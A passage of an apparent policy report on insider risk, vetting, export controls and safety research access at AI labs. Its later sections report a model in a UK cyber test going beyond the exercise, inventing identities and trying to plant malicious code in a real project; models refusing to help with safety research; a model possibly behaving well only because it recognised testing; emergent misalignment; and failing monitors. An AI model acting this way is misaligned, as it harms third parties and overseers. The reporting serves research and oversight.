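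Some impostors would also pass a nationality check. North Korean workers have obtained remote jobs at American technology companies by using stolen American identities, which make them look low-risk on paper.

In both cases, conduct was a better sign of risk than nationality. Ding had an undisclosed second career, and the complaint describes Alfozan visiting a room where he had no reason to be. An employer can look for either kind of behaviour in staff of any nationality.

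### What the companies do

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Identity checks before hiring help catch applicants using false identities but do little about later pressure on employees.

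*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing and summarises a Financial Times investigation into how companies protect themselves. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.

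OpenAI has hired from the CIA as well. Its head of corporate security, who joined in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. The company keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, with different access rules, and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, the group working on the most advanced models has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

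People who have worked in counterintelligence know how foreign intelligence services approach a target, which a typical human resources department does not. But the companies publish almost nothing about the results of their screening, such as how many applicants they reject, how often alerts are mistaken, or whether the rejected applicants come mainly from a few countries. Much of the Financial Times' account relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Outsiders can therefore see that the companies are putting more effort into security but can't tell whether it works.

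The separate areas at OpenAI did not prevent the alleged bugging. If the complaint is accurate, an engineer could walk into the executive conference room without authority to use it. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, which suggests that its searches or monitoring worked reasonably well, but prosecutors say Alfozan already had weeks of recordings by then.

### Security levels and graduated vetting

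How much screening a lab needs depends on whom it wants to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American think tank RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably defeat.

| Level | Attacker the lab should be able to stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
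| SL3 | A criminal gang or an ordinary insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Stopping an employee with a grudge is an SL3 problem, while stopping one whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, trained and paid is harder, closer to SL4 or SL5. Anthropic drew a similar line in May 2025, when it adopted stronger protections for its models. Its standard at the time was meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that work through a compromised employee. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take at least five years and help from national security agencies.

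The SL5 Task Force, named after the top level, proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls in its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, according to Just Security. Graduated vetting means that a company examines people more closely as their access becomes more dangerous. The government similarly sorts its own jobs by the damage that the person in each could do.

Just Security describes how a lab might match screening to each employee's access. For most employees, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether their names appear on government lists. It would also look into the foreign contacts of anyone who queries unreleased models or runs tests for weapons or hacking abilities. The few people who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill out a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuing checks, under standards similar to the government's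 clearance guidelines.

Under such a scheme, a lab could leave most of its sales staff and web developers alone but would screen safety researchers much more closely. Anyone who tests for dangerous capabilities belongs in at least the middle group, and access to a model without safeguards could put them in the top one. An interpretability researcher such as Jun would probably fall into the top group if he could copy the weights, but he might stay in the middle one if he studied them through an interface that kept them on the company's servers.

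### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a good test will mostly flag innocent people when the thing it screens for is rare. The National Research Council, an American scientific body, worked through an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The study was requested by the Energy Department, which was giving lie-detector tests to scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person 90 percent of the time. The council thought this was more accurate than the evidence supported for screening employees.

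An examiner has to decide how suspicious a score must be before someone fails. With a low threshold, the test catches eight of the ten spies but also fails 1,598 honest people. With a high threshold, it fails only 39 honest people, but eight of the spies pass. The table also applies these error rates to an AI lab with 2,000 staff and two spies. The fractions are averages over many such labs.

| Staff | Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Honest people flagged |
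|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| 10,000 | High | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| 2,000 | Low | 1.6 | 0.4 | 320 |
| 2,000 | High | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8 |

A smaller workforce means fewer false alarms, but each alarm is no more reliable. The chance that a flagged person really is a spy is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of spies in the workforce, *s* is the share of spies the test catches and *f* is the share of honest people it flags. At the low threshold these are 0.001, 0.8 and 0.16, so the chance is about 0.5 percent, or one in 200. At the high threshold it rises to about one in 20, but there is a 64 percent chance that both of the lab's spies pass.

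If a test caught 80 percent of spies, it could flag only about one honest employee in 1,250 for half of the people it flagged to be spies. At the low threshold, it flags one honest employee in six. No known method of judging character or loyalty comes close to one in 1,250. An American lab couldn't use the polygraph because federal law bars most private employers from doing so, but the same arithmetic applies to interviews, questionnaires and software that scores employees' behaviour.

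The figure of two spies in 2,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how many spies work at AI labs. If there were 20 instead, about one in 21 people flagged at the low threshold would be a spy. A lab with good reason to think it was a priority target could therefore justify more screening than an ordinary technology company.

A sensible employer could treat a failed first test as a reason to look again, rather than dismiss everyone who failed. Suppose the lab gives the 320 honest people and the spies it has flagged a second check that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. About 51 honest people would fail again, along with 1.3 spies on average, so roughly one in 40 of the people still under suspicion would be a spy. But the lab would miss more spies than it did with one test. The second check may also repeat the first one's mistakes. If family in China counts against people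 in both, Mei will fail both for the same reason.

Repeated checks help most when the later ones look for a different kind of evidence, such as a payment from a foreign company or a copied file. A suspicious score alone is not a good reason for an employer to remove anyone, because the employer would remove the wrong person 199 times out of 200.

Graduated vetting also reduces the problem. If only 40 people can copy the weights, a test that wrongly flags 16 percent of honest people will flag about six of them, few enough for a security team to investigate carefully. This works only if the lab keeps the group small. Keeping it small doesn't make spies rare within it, since a spy would try to get one of those 40 jobs.

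### Whether screening deters

Screening can deter spies as well as catch them, so a count of those caught leaves out part of its effect. A foreign intelligence service may avoid sending an agent to a lab that checks identities and foreign contacts, and an employee who knows that the company logs every download may decide not to steal. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests could deter some people and prompt others to confess, even if the tests were poor at detecting lies.

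Deterrence is probably the best argument for screening everyone lightly, but it's hard to test because a theft that somebody decided against leaves no record. It also makes each alarm less reliable, so a security team could be doing its job well even if almost all its alarms are false. If screening persuades one of the lab's two spies to stay away, the test still flags about 320 honest people, and only one in 400 of those flagged is a spy.

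Deterrence depends on what people believe about the screening, and some people have little reason to fear it. An impostor who fails an identity check can apply to the next company under another name. A trained agent may know the test is weak. Aldrich Ames, an American CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow, and passing them probably helped protect him. The threat of prison doesn't deter everyone either. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, he was recording meetings eight months after a jury in the same city convicted Ding.

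Screening may also deter honest applicants. A researcher with parents in Shanghai might turn down a job that involves repeated questions about them, and the employer would never learn why. An employer that credits screening with deterring spies should also weigh the loss of these applicants.

### Limiting what one person can take

A lab can also set up its systems to limit the harm a dishonest employee can do. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew this lesson from the Alfozan case and called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

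Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise any access to its model weights. Under such a rule, a spy needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. If a lab of 2,000 people has two spies and the system picks the second approver at random, it has a one in 1,999 chance of picking the other spy. It is much more likely to pick a colleague who approves requests without reading them.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Frontier models are large, so a slow connection makes them hard to steal. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the connection allows ten gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days, which gives the security team many chances to notice. Hardly any honest work requires sending a model's weights outside the company, so an alarm for this can have a very low error rate, which is a large advantage over trying to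 judge who is loyal.

Alarms for more ordinary behaviour are less reliable. A system that wrongly flags each of 2,000 employees on one working day in a thousand will produce about 500 false alarms a year. Google's experience with Ding suggests how evidence can go unread among ordinary records.

Limits on data also do little to protect secrets that take up little space. An hour of compressed speech takes about 30 megabytes, so a recorder could hold months of executive meetings. The text of Ding's 2,000 pages would easily fit on the cheapest memory stick. Neither man needed a model's weights to obtain valuable information, and someone who understands a new training method can leave with it in their head. A company has to restrict who hears such secrets or trust the people who do.

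Restricting access can also hinder safety research. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives its users may need to compare its weights, its training data and the training team's notes, which a careful security officer would rather keep apart. Working on the weights through a good interface hinders her fairly little. But if the lab also withholds the notes, she may spend weeks rediscovering something a colleague could have told her in a short conversation.

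## How a lab may sort its staff by access: control plans and employment law

A lab that restricts which staff may access its weights or training code must comply with both export controls and employment law. Showing controlled code to a foreign employee without a required license is an illegal export, but a lab that excludes every foreigner to avoid this risk may be liable for discrimination. Companies manage the export risk with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing which staff may access which controlled technology, and employment law limits the restrictions a plan can include.

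### What a control plan contains

A company submits its control plan when it applies for a deemed export licence, and BIS can later ask for its procedures for meeting the licence conditions. A company without a licence can still write a plan to prevent accidental releases. BIS looks for six elements, listed here with an example of each at an AI lab.

| Element | What the company sets out | Illustration |
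|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | Who is responsible, and that managers will support them | A named export officer can stop an experiment |
| Physical security | Which rooms and machines hold controlled technology, and who may enter | The room where staff discuss a controlled design has its own badge list |
| Information security | Which accounts can open which files, and what the system records | Only US persons and licensed staff can open a folder of controlled code |
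| Personnel screening | How the company decides who may have access | An officer checks whether a new team member needs a licence |
| Training | What staff must know before they start | Engineers learn that explaining controlled code aloud can be an export |
| Self-evaluation | How the company checks that people follow the plan | An auditor compares the folder's access list with current visas and licences |

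*Technology Control Plans Best Practices*, a guide for research institutions, recommends starting from a template and adapting it to each project. That advice suits AI labs, where a team can move from harmless to controlled work by asking a model a different question.

### Logs and tiers

Khawam and Schnabel, who argue that a model's answers can be exports, adapt the control plan to AI labs in a Just Security article. Companies in other industries log who opened which stored file. An internal model can write controlled information that no file contains, so they want labs to log what employees ask and what the model answers. The logs would deter misuse, help the lab find violations, and give it the records it needs if it decides to report one itself.

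The article doesn't discuss who should read the logs. If a model's answer is controlled technology, the logged copy is too, so a Chinese security engineer might need a licence to review the log of a weapons test.

The logs would accompany graduated vetting, with the deepest checks only for the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards. But vetting doesn't replace a licence, so a lab has to assess each person's legal status and trustworthiness separately. Jun, the Chinese interpretability researcher on a work visa, could pass the strictest check and still need a licence to read controlled code. An American with large gambling debts needs no licence, but the lab may not want to trust him with the weights.

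### The substantive contacts test

For deciding whom to trust, Khawam and Schnabel point to a test that the State Department wrote for foreign companies receiving American military technology. Earlier rules had effectively made those companies collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. According to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), this conflicted with privacy and labour laws abroad. The State Department's rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), gave the companies another option.

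The current text of section 126.18 is in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*. It lets an approved foreign company share unclassified technical data with regular employees from third countries if their host government has cleared them. Otherwise, the company must have them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. These contacts include:

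- regular travel to such a country, or a home there
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- any other act that suggests a risk of diversion

The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request. Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone, but the company must presume a risk of diversion if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China. BIS's similar rule for offices abroad includes the same presumption.

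The test is better than a nationality rule at identifying people like Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, because it lists ties like his secret work with two companies in China. A German engineer on a Chinese company's payroll would fail it too. But a strict reading would exclude almost any Chinese citizen with family at home, and so would in effect screen by nationality again. Companies don't have to read the test strictly, since DDTC, the State Department office that runs the ITAR, calls "substantive contact" a discretionary standard. A company that is still unsure can ask DDTC for guidance as a last resort.

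The same section also lets regular employees qualify without contact screening if they are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, usually after they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

An American lab can't use either route to avoid a licence for its staff in California, because the section covers only foreign employers. It can still use the same questions in its own screening.

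### What discrimination law forbids

Federal law (8 U.S.C. § 1324b) bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status or national origin when they hire, recruit or fire. The ban on citizenship discrimination protects only citizens and other US nationals, refugees, people granted asylum, and most green-card holders. Green-card holders can lose it if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The ban on national-origin discrimination protects anyone with permission to work, including Jun. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers national-origin discrimination by larger employers instead.

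Section 1324b allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab can use this exception when a job needs a security clearance, but the deemed export rule rarely requires such discrimination. BIS takes its definition of a "protected individual" from section 1324b and also exempts all green-card holders. A lab that follows the export definition exactly will therefore not exclude anyone protected by the ban on citizenship discrimination.

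Title VII is harder to reconcile with export law. It covers hiring, assignments and other conditions of work. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that it doesn't forbid discrimination by citizenship alone, but an employer can't use a citizenship rule as cover for excluding people of one national origin. Title VII also has an exception for national security requirements. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) warns that little authoritative guidance exists on how these laws interact.

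According to Covington, an employer may adopt a policy of never applying for export licences. It can then turn down applicants who would need one, if it states the policy in the job posting and bases each decision on whether the applicant needs a licence. An employer that has no such policy and simply assumes foreigners are ineligible risks breaking the law.

### Employers that went too far

The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains hiring requirements. An employer should check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and should tell workers why it is asking. It should also keep this check separate from Form I-9, on which every new employee proves their right to work. Workers choose which of the accepted documents to show for Form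 I-9, but an export check may need proof of citizenship or immigration status, so an employer that combines the two can demand documents it has no right to see.

General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department accused it of this mistake. The department said the company also made green-card holders show an unexpired foreign passport, which export law doesn't require. In the department's *Settlement Agreement*, General Motors denied wrongdoing but agreed to store the two sets of documents separately and name a different contact person for each process.

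Other employers misread who counts as a US person. Covington reports that Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $37,008 in 2021 after allegedly limiting 12 mechanics' jobs to citizens. American CyberSystems, a staffing company, advertised jobs only to citizens and green-card holders, which the Justice Department said discriminated against refugees and people granted asylum. The Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* records that in March 2026 a Miami manufacturer promised to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person.

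The largest of these cases ended without a ruling on export law. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law to avoid hiring refugees and people granted asylum, including for jobs as cooks and baristas. SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional. The department dropped the case in early 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped*, 2025).

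A single EAR violation can bring a civil fine of about $374,000, slightly more than General Motors paid over practices that lasted more than two years. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a lab to exclude too many people rather than too few. That argument is weaker at AI labs, where high salaries can make back pay expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million, including a $2 million back-pay fund, over fewer than ten jobs, which is more than $320,000 per job. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* accuses them of the opposite bias, favouring visa holders over American workers while sponsoring staff for green cards. HR Dive reports that both companies denied the allegations.

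Enforcement now concentrates on that kind of case. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026) counts 15 citizenship-discrimination settlements in a year. It also reports that in October the Labor Department stopped processing eight large technology companies' applications for the certification that usually comes before a sponsored green card. Green card holders do not need a deemed export licence, so a researcher stuck at this stage remains a foreign person under the export rules for longer.

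### California's law on background reports

A lab in California faces another limit when it hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background. Just Security explains that the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A foreign agent who reads the report learns what the investigators know and perhaps how they found out.

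Screening works badly when almost everyone it flags is innocent, and honest applicants then need their copy of the report. An applicant who reads it may be able to show that investigators confused her with someone of the same name. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, has defended the act's privacy protections in court, though in a case about tenants.

The act does allow such checks with notice and permission. The provisions Lyons criticises concern reports by third parties, so a lab with its own investigators may have less trouble with them. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined AI jobs. Either change would protect the investigators' methods but make it harder for a wrongly suspected researcher to correct the mistake.

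### One team, four people

Suppose Jun works on an interpretability team of four. Ruth is an American citizen. Farid is an Iranian citizen who has asylum in the United States. Lena is a German citizen and, like Jun, is on a work visa. The team needs training code that requires a licence for China but not for Germany. The team also helps with a weapons test that could produce information covered by the ITAR, and with a classified test. The lab's weights need no licence.

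| Task | Ruth | Farid | Lena | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a licence |
| Run the weapons test | Yes | Yes | Only with State Department authorisation | Almost certainly not, since the policy is to deny licences |
| Read the classified test | Only with a clearance | Almost certainly not | Only with a Limited Access Authorization | Almost certainly not |
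| Copy the raw weights | After the deepest check | After the deepest check | After the deepest check | After the deepest check |

The lab's export officer may ask all four whether they are US persons, because their jobs all involve controlled technology. She should list every category of US person, so that Farid can see he belongs to one. He can prove it with his asylum papers and doesn't need to show an Iranian passport. She then asks Lena and Jun for their most recent citizenship or permanent residency and, for the weapons test, every citizenship they have ever held. Covington advises export officers to tell the people who make hiring decisions only whether someone needs a licence, though colleagues in a team of four will probably guess what the officer withholds.

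The lab may keep Jun away from the training code until it has a licence, and may keep him and Lena out of the weapons test. Export rules give it no reason to keep Farid away from the code or the test, although he is a citizen of a country that the United States sanctions more heavily than China.

A manager who advertises the weapons-testing job for "US citizens only" complies with the ITAR but illegally excludes applicants like Farid, unless a government contract requires citizens. Taking Farid off the test after hiring him is less clearly illegal under section 1324b, which covers hiring and firing, but Title VII might apply.

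A lab that bars anyone born in China from controlled technology can break both employment law and export law. The rule excludes an American citizen born in Shanghai, which is national-origin discrimination, and admits a Chinese citizen born in Singapore, whose access requires a licence. If the lab instead asks nobody about citizenship, it treats all staff equally but breaks export law when an employee who needs a licence opens a controlled file without one.

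If Jun must fill out the long questionnaire, the deepest check, before he can copy the weights, Ruth must too. Even then, its questions about family abroad will count against Jun and Farid more often than against Ruth. Title VII can also bar a neutral rule that disproportionately harms people of one national origin, unless the employer can show that the job requires it. The lab would have a better defence if it asked only about ties that a foreign government could plausibly use, and asked only staff whose jobs involve access to the weights.

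An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would immediately require Lena and Jun to have a licence to use the model at all, while Ruth and Farid could carry on. The lab would have a legal reason to end Lena and Jun's access, but not to fire them.

### The case against tiers

Khawam and Schnabel argue that a good control plan limits the burden of licensing to a few roles. But at an AI lab, safety researchers hold many of those roles, so a plan could leave 95 percent of the staff unaffected and still restrict most of the people who test models for dangerous capabilities.

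Tiers also interrupt conversation faster than the number of excluded people suggests. Ruth's team has six possible pairs of colleagues. If Jun can't see the training code, only three pairs can discuss it freely. On the weapons test, with Lena and Jun both out, only Ruth and Farid can. In general, if *k* members of a team of *n* have access, the share of pairs who can talk freely is

*k*(*k* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

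If seven of ten people have access, both people have it in 47 percent of the possible pairs. Counting pairs this way overstates the loss if most conversations are about uncontrolled matters, and understates it if an excluded person is the one everybody asks for help.

The same people will also tend to be excluded or delayed each time. Jun is excluded or delayed on three of the four tasks for reasons unrelated to his conduct, and he may find the fourth harder to get because of his family. After a few such projects, he will have less experience with the lab's best models than Ruth, so a manager choosing who leads the next study could pass him over on merit.

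Tiers still hold back much less safety research than barring every foreign national from the model would, which some officials had considered before June 2026. A lab can reduce the loss further by restricting tasks rather than people, and by letting researchers study weights through an interface that doesn't allow copying. It could also use the plan's self-evaluation to record which experiments the restrictions delayed or stopped. BIS's six elements don't include such a record, so a lab could follow its plan without knowing how much safety research it had lost.

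## How much safety research depends on foreign nationals and outsiders

AI companies don't publish how many experiments their access rules have delayed or stopped. The likely loss of research depends on how many safety researchers are foreign persons or work outside the companies, and on how much of their work needs access that only a company can give.

### Who does the research

CSET estimates that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security also cites figures from MacroPolo, a think-tank project that tracked where AI researchers study and work. Thirty-eight percent of people with papers at NeurIPS 2024 and similar top conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. About 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. The 38 percent figure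 needs some care because MacroPolo's 2022 edition gave the same number for a narrower group, top researchers at American institutions.

Neither source uses the legal definition of a foreign person. CSET's 70 percent includes an engineer who came from India as a child and became a citizen, an American from Ohio with a doctorate from Cambridge, and Mei, who has a green card. MacroPolo sorts people by where they went to university, so its Chinese group includes a naturalised American who studied in Beijing but not a Chinese citizen who studied in Toronto.

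The 70 percent is a rough ceiling on the share of leading researchers who are foreign persons. Almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen, so nearly all the foreign persons who work there are foreign-born and fall within CSET's group. If half of that group are citizens, green-card holders or refugees, 35 percent of leading researchers are foreign persons. If three quarters are, the share is 17.5 percent. Even at the lower share, 62 percent of randomly assigned teams of five would include at least one foreign person. At 35 percent, 88 percent would.

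These estimates leave out people who work abroad. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and several of the main outside testing teams are British. Their British staff are foreign persons too.

There seems to be no public count of safety researchers by citizenship. Interpretability papers list their authors' employers but not their citizenship, which can't be inferred from surnames, since a researcher with a Chinese surname may be a US citizen by birth.

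Fellowship eligibility rules at least show who may enter the field. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, accepts applicants from abroad and has run programmes in Berkeley and London. Anthropic's 2025 call for its Fellows programme required permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company did not sponsor visas. A Chinese graduate with a temporary American work permit could therefore apply, though she would be a foreign person under export law.

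Anthropic also said that its fellows would mainly use outside tools, such as downloadable models and the public interfaces to closed ones. A fellowship run this way rarely raises a deemed export question. Many newcomers therefore learn safety research without access to a frontier model's internals.

### What downloadable models can teach

Research on emergent misalignment shows that outsiders can find faults in a closed model without the company's help. In early 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues, who worked outside OpenAI, used its public retraining service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The service let the researchers see what the model did, but not what had changed inside it.

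They found the same effect in a downloadable model, so anyone else could study it too. A few months later, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. In a companion paper, they found a pattern in the activations that went with the bad answers. Removing it made the bad answers much rarer, even in models they had trained on different data. Jun could have done all of this without a licence.

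OpenAI's own researchers then found a pattern inside GPT-4o that they linked to a "toxic persona", and showed that retraining on a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. This was valuable because it showed that a similar mechanism operated in a model that millions of people used. But outsiders had already discovered the fault and worked out much of the explanation.

The method works only when a small model has the same fault as a large one, or when researchers can train a similar fault into it.

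Some questions are about one particular model, and researchers can't answer them by studying a substitute. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it could tell that it was being tested. Its researchers suppressed the internal patterns that went with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This experiment required white-box access to the model. An outsider who could only send it questions could not have checked why it behaved well.

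### What outside testers found with a company's help

A lot of useful testing needs a company's cooperation but not access to its model weights. The UK AI Security Institute tested four frontier models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether they would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, which could slow that research.

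The institute has also had deeper access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for its work on their safeguards, along with the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses, which OpenAI used to improve its classifiers and enforcement. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given British government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and data from the classifiers.

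The institute also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the American government, the institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a narrower method within days of the release.

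An order like the one Commerce issued that month would have stopped the British tests if it had come before them, unless the institute had first obtained a licence. The American teams could have continued, so the loss would have been only what the British alone would have found. If each of three teams independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 66 percent, and it falls to 51 percent with only two teams. Losing the British team matters less if all the teams try the same attacks, and more if it knows methods that the others don't.

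The institute's later test of Mythos 5 is a good example of a foreign team finding something important. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, Ticong reports, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

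The setup was unusual, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the institute had found a serious fault in a model that Anthropic and others had already examined at length. Anthropic investigated, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its containment. In a later simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

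### What companies have refused

Anthropic did not let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations had access, and that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American developers. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it at about the same time.

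Anthropic had not explained the decision when these reports appeared. Commerce had lifted its controls on the earlier models two months before, and no published order covered Mythos 5.1. The company may have been avoiding another dispute with Commerce, reacting to the incident in the institute's tests, or acting for some unrelated reason. Whatever the reason, the British testers lost access because of a company's decision, so they could not apply for a licence or appeal a refusal.

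A company may also give outsiders access without permission to publish what they saw. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the company's models up to mid-July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

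The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled researcher with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

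Jurkovic and colleagues needed only a document to reach this view, not weights or training code. A company can share a document with an outsider much more safely than it can share a model. Export rules can still restrict a foreign reviewer's access if the document contains controlled technology, but descriptions of incidents will often contain none.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic then went further in October, when the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

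*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

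In August, Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring answer, that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

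Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

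In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues against relying on this kind of arrangement. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's claim against an accepted standard. Other researchers need the evidence to develop one. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a working attack, but a weaker reason to withhold how often the company's monitoring fails, since an attacker learns little from the rate alone.

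Still, some faults are visible only from inside a company and can't be found by testing its public product. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. At Anthropic, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web reported that this affected 133 million chats.

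Embedded evaluation could make nationality matter more for outsiders. An outsider who only queries a public model seldom receives controlled technology, but one with employee-like access may see code and weights. Commerce has never enforced the 2025 weights rule. If it did, a foreign METR evaluator would need a licence to see covered weights, while a foreign engineer permanently employed by Anthropic would not. Evaluators may also belong to foreign organisations. Faculty, a London company that Accenture bought, leads the work described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). According to the announcement, no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

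### Models that nobody outside can use

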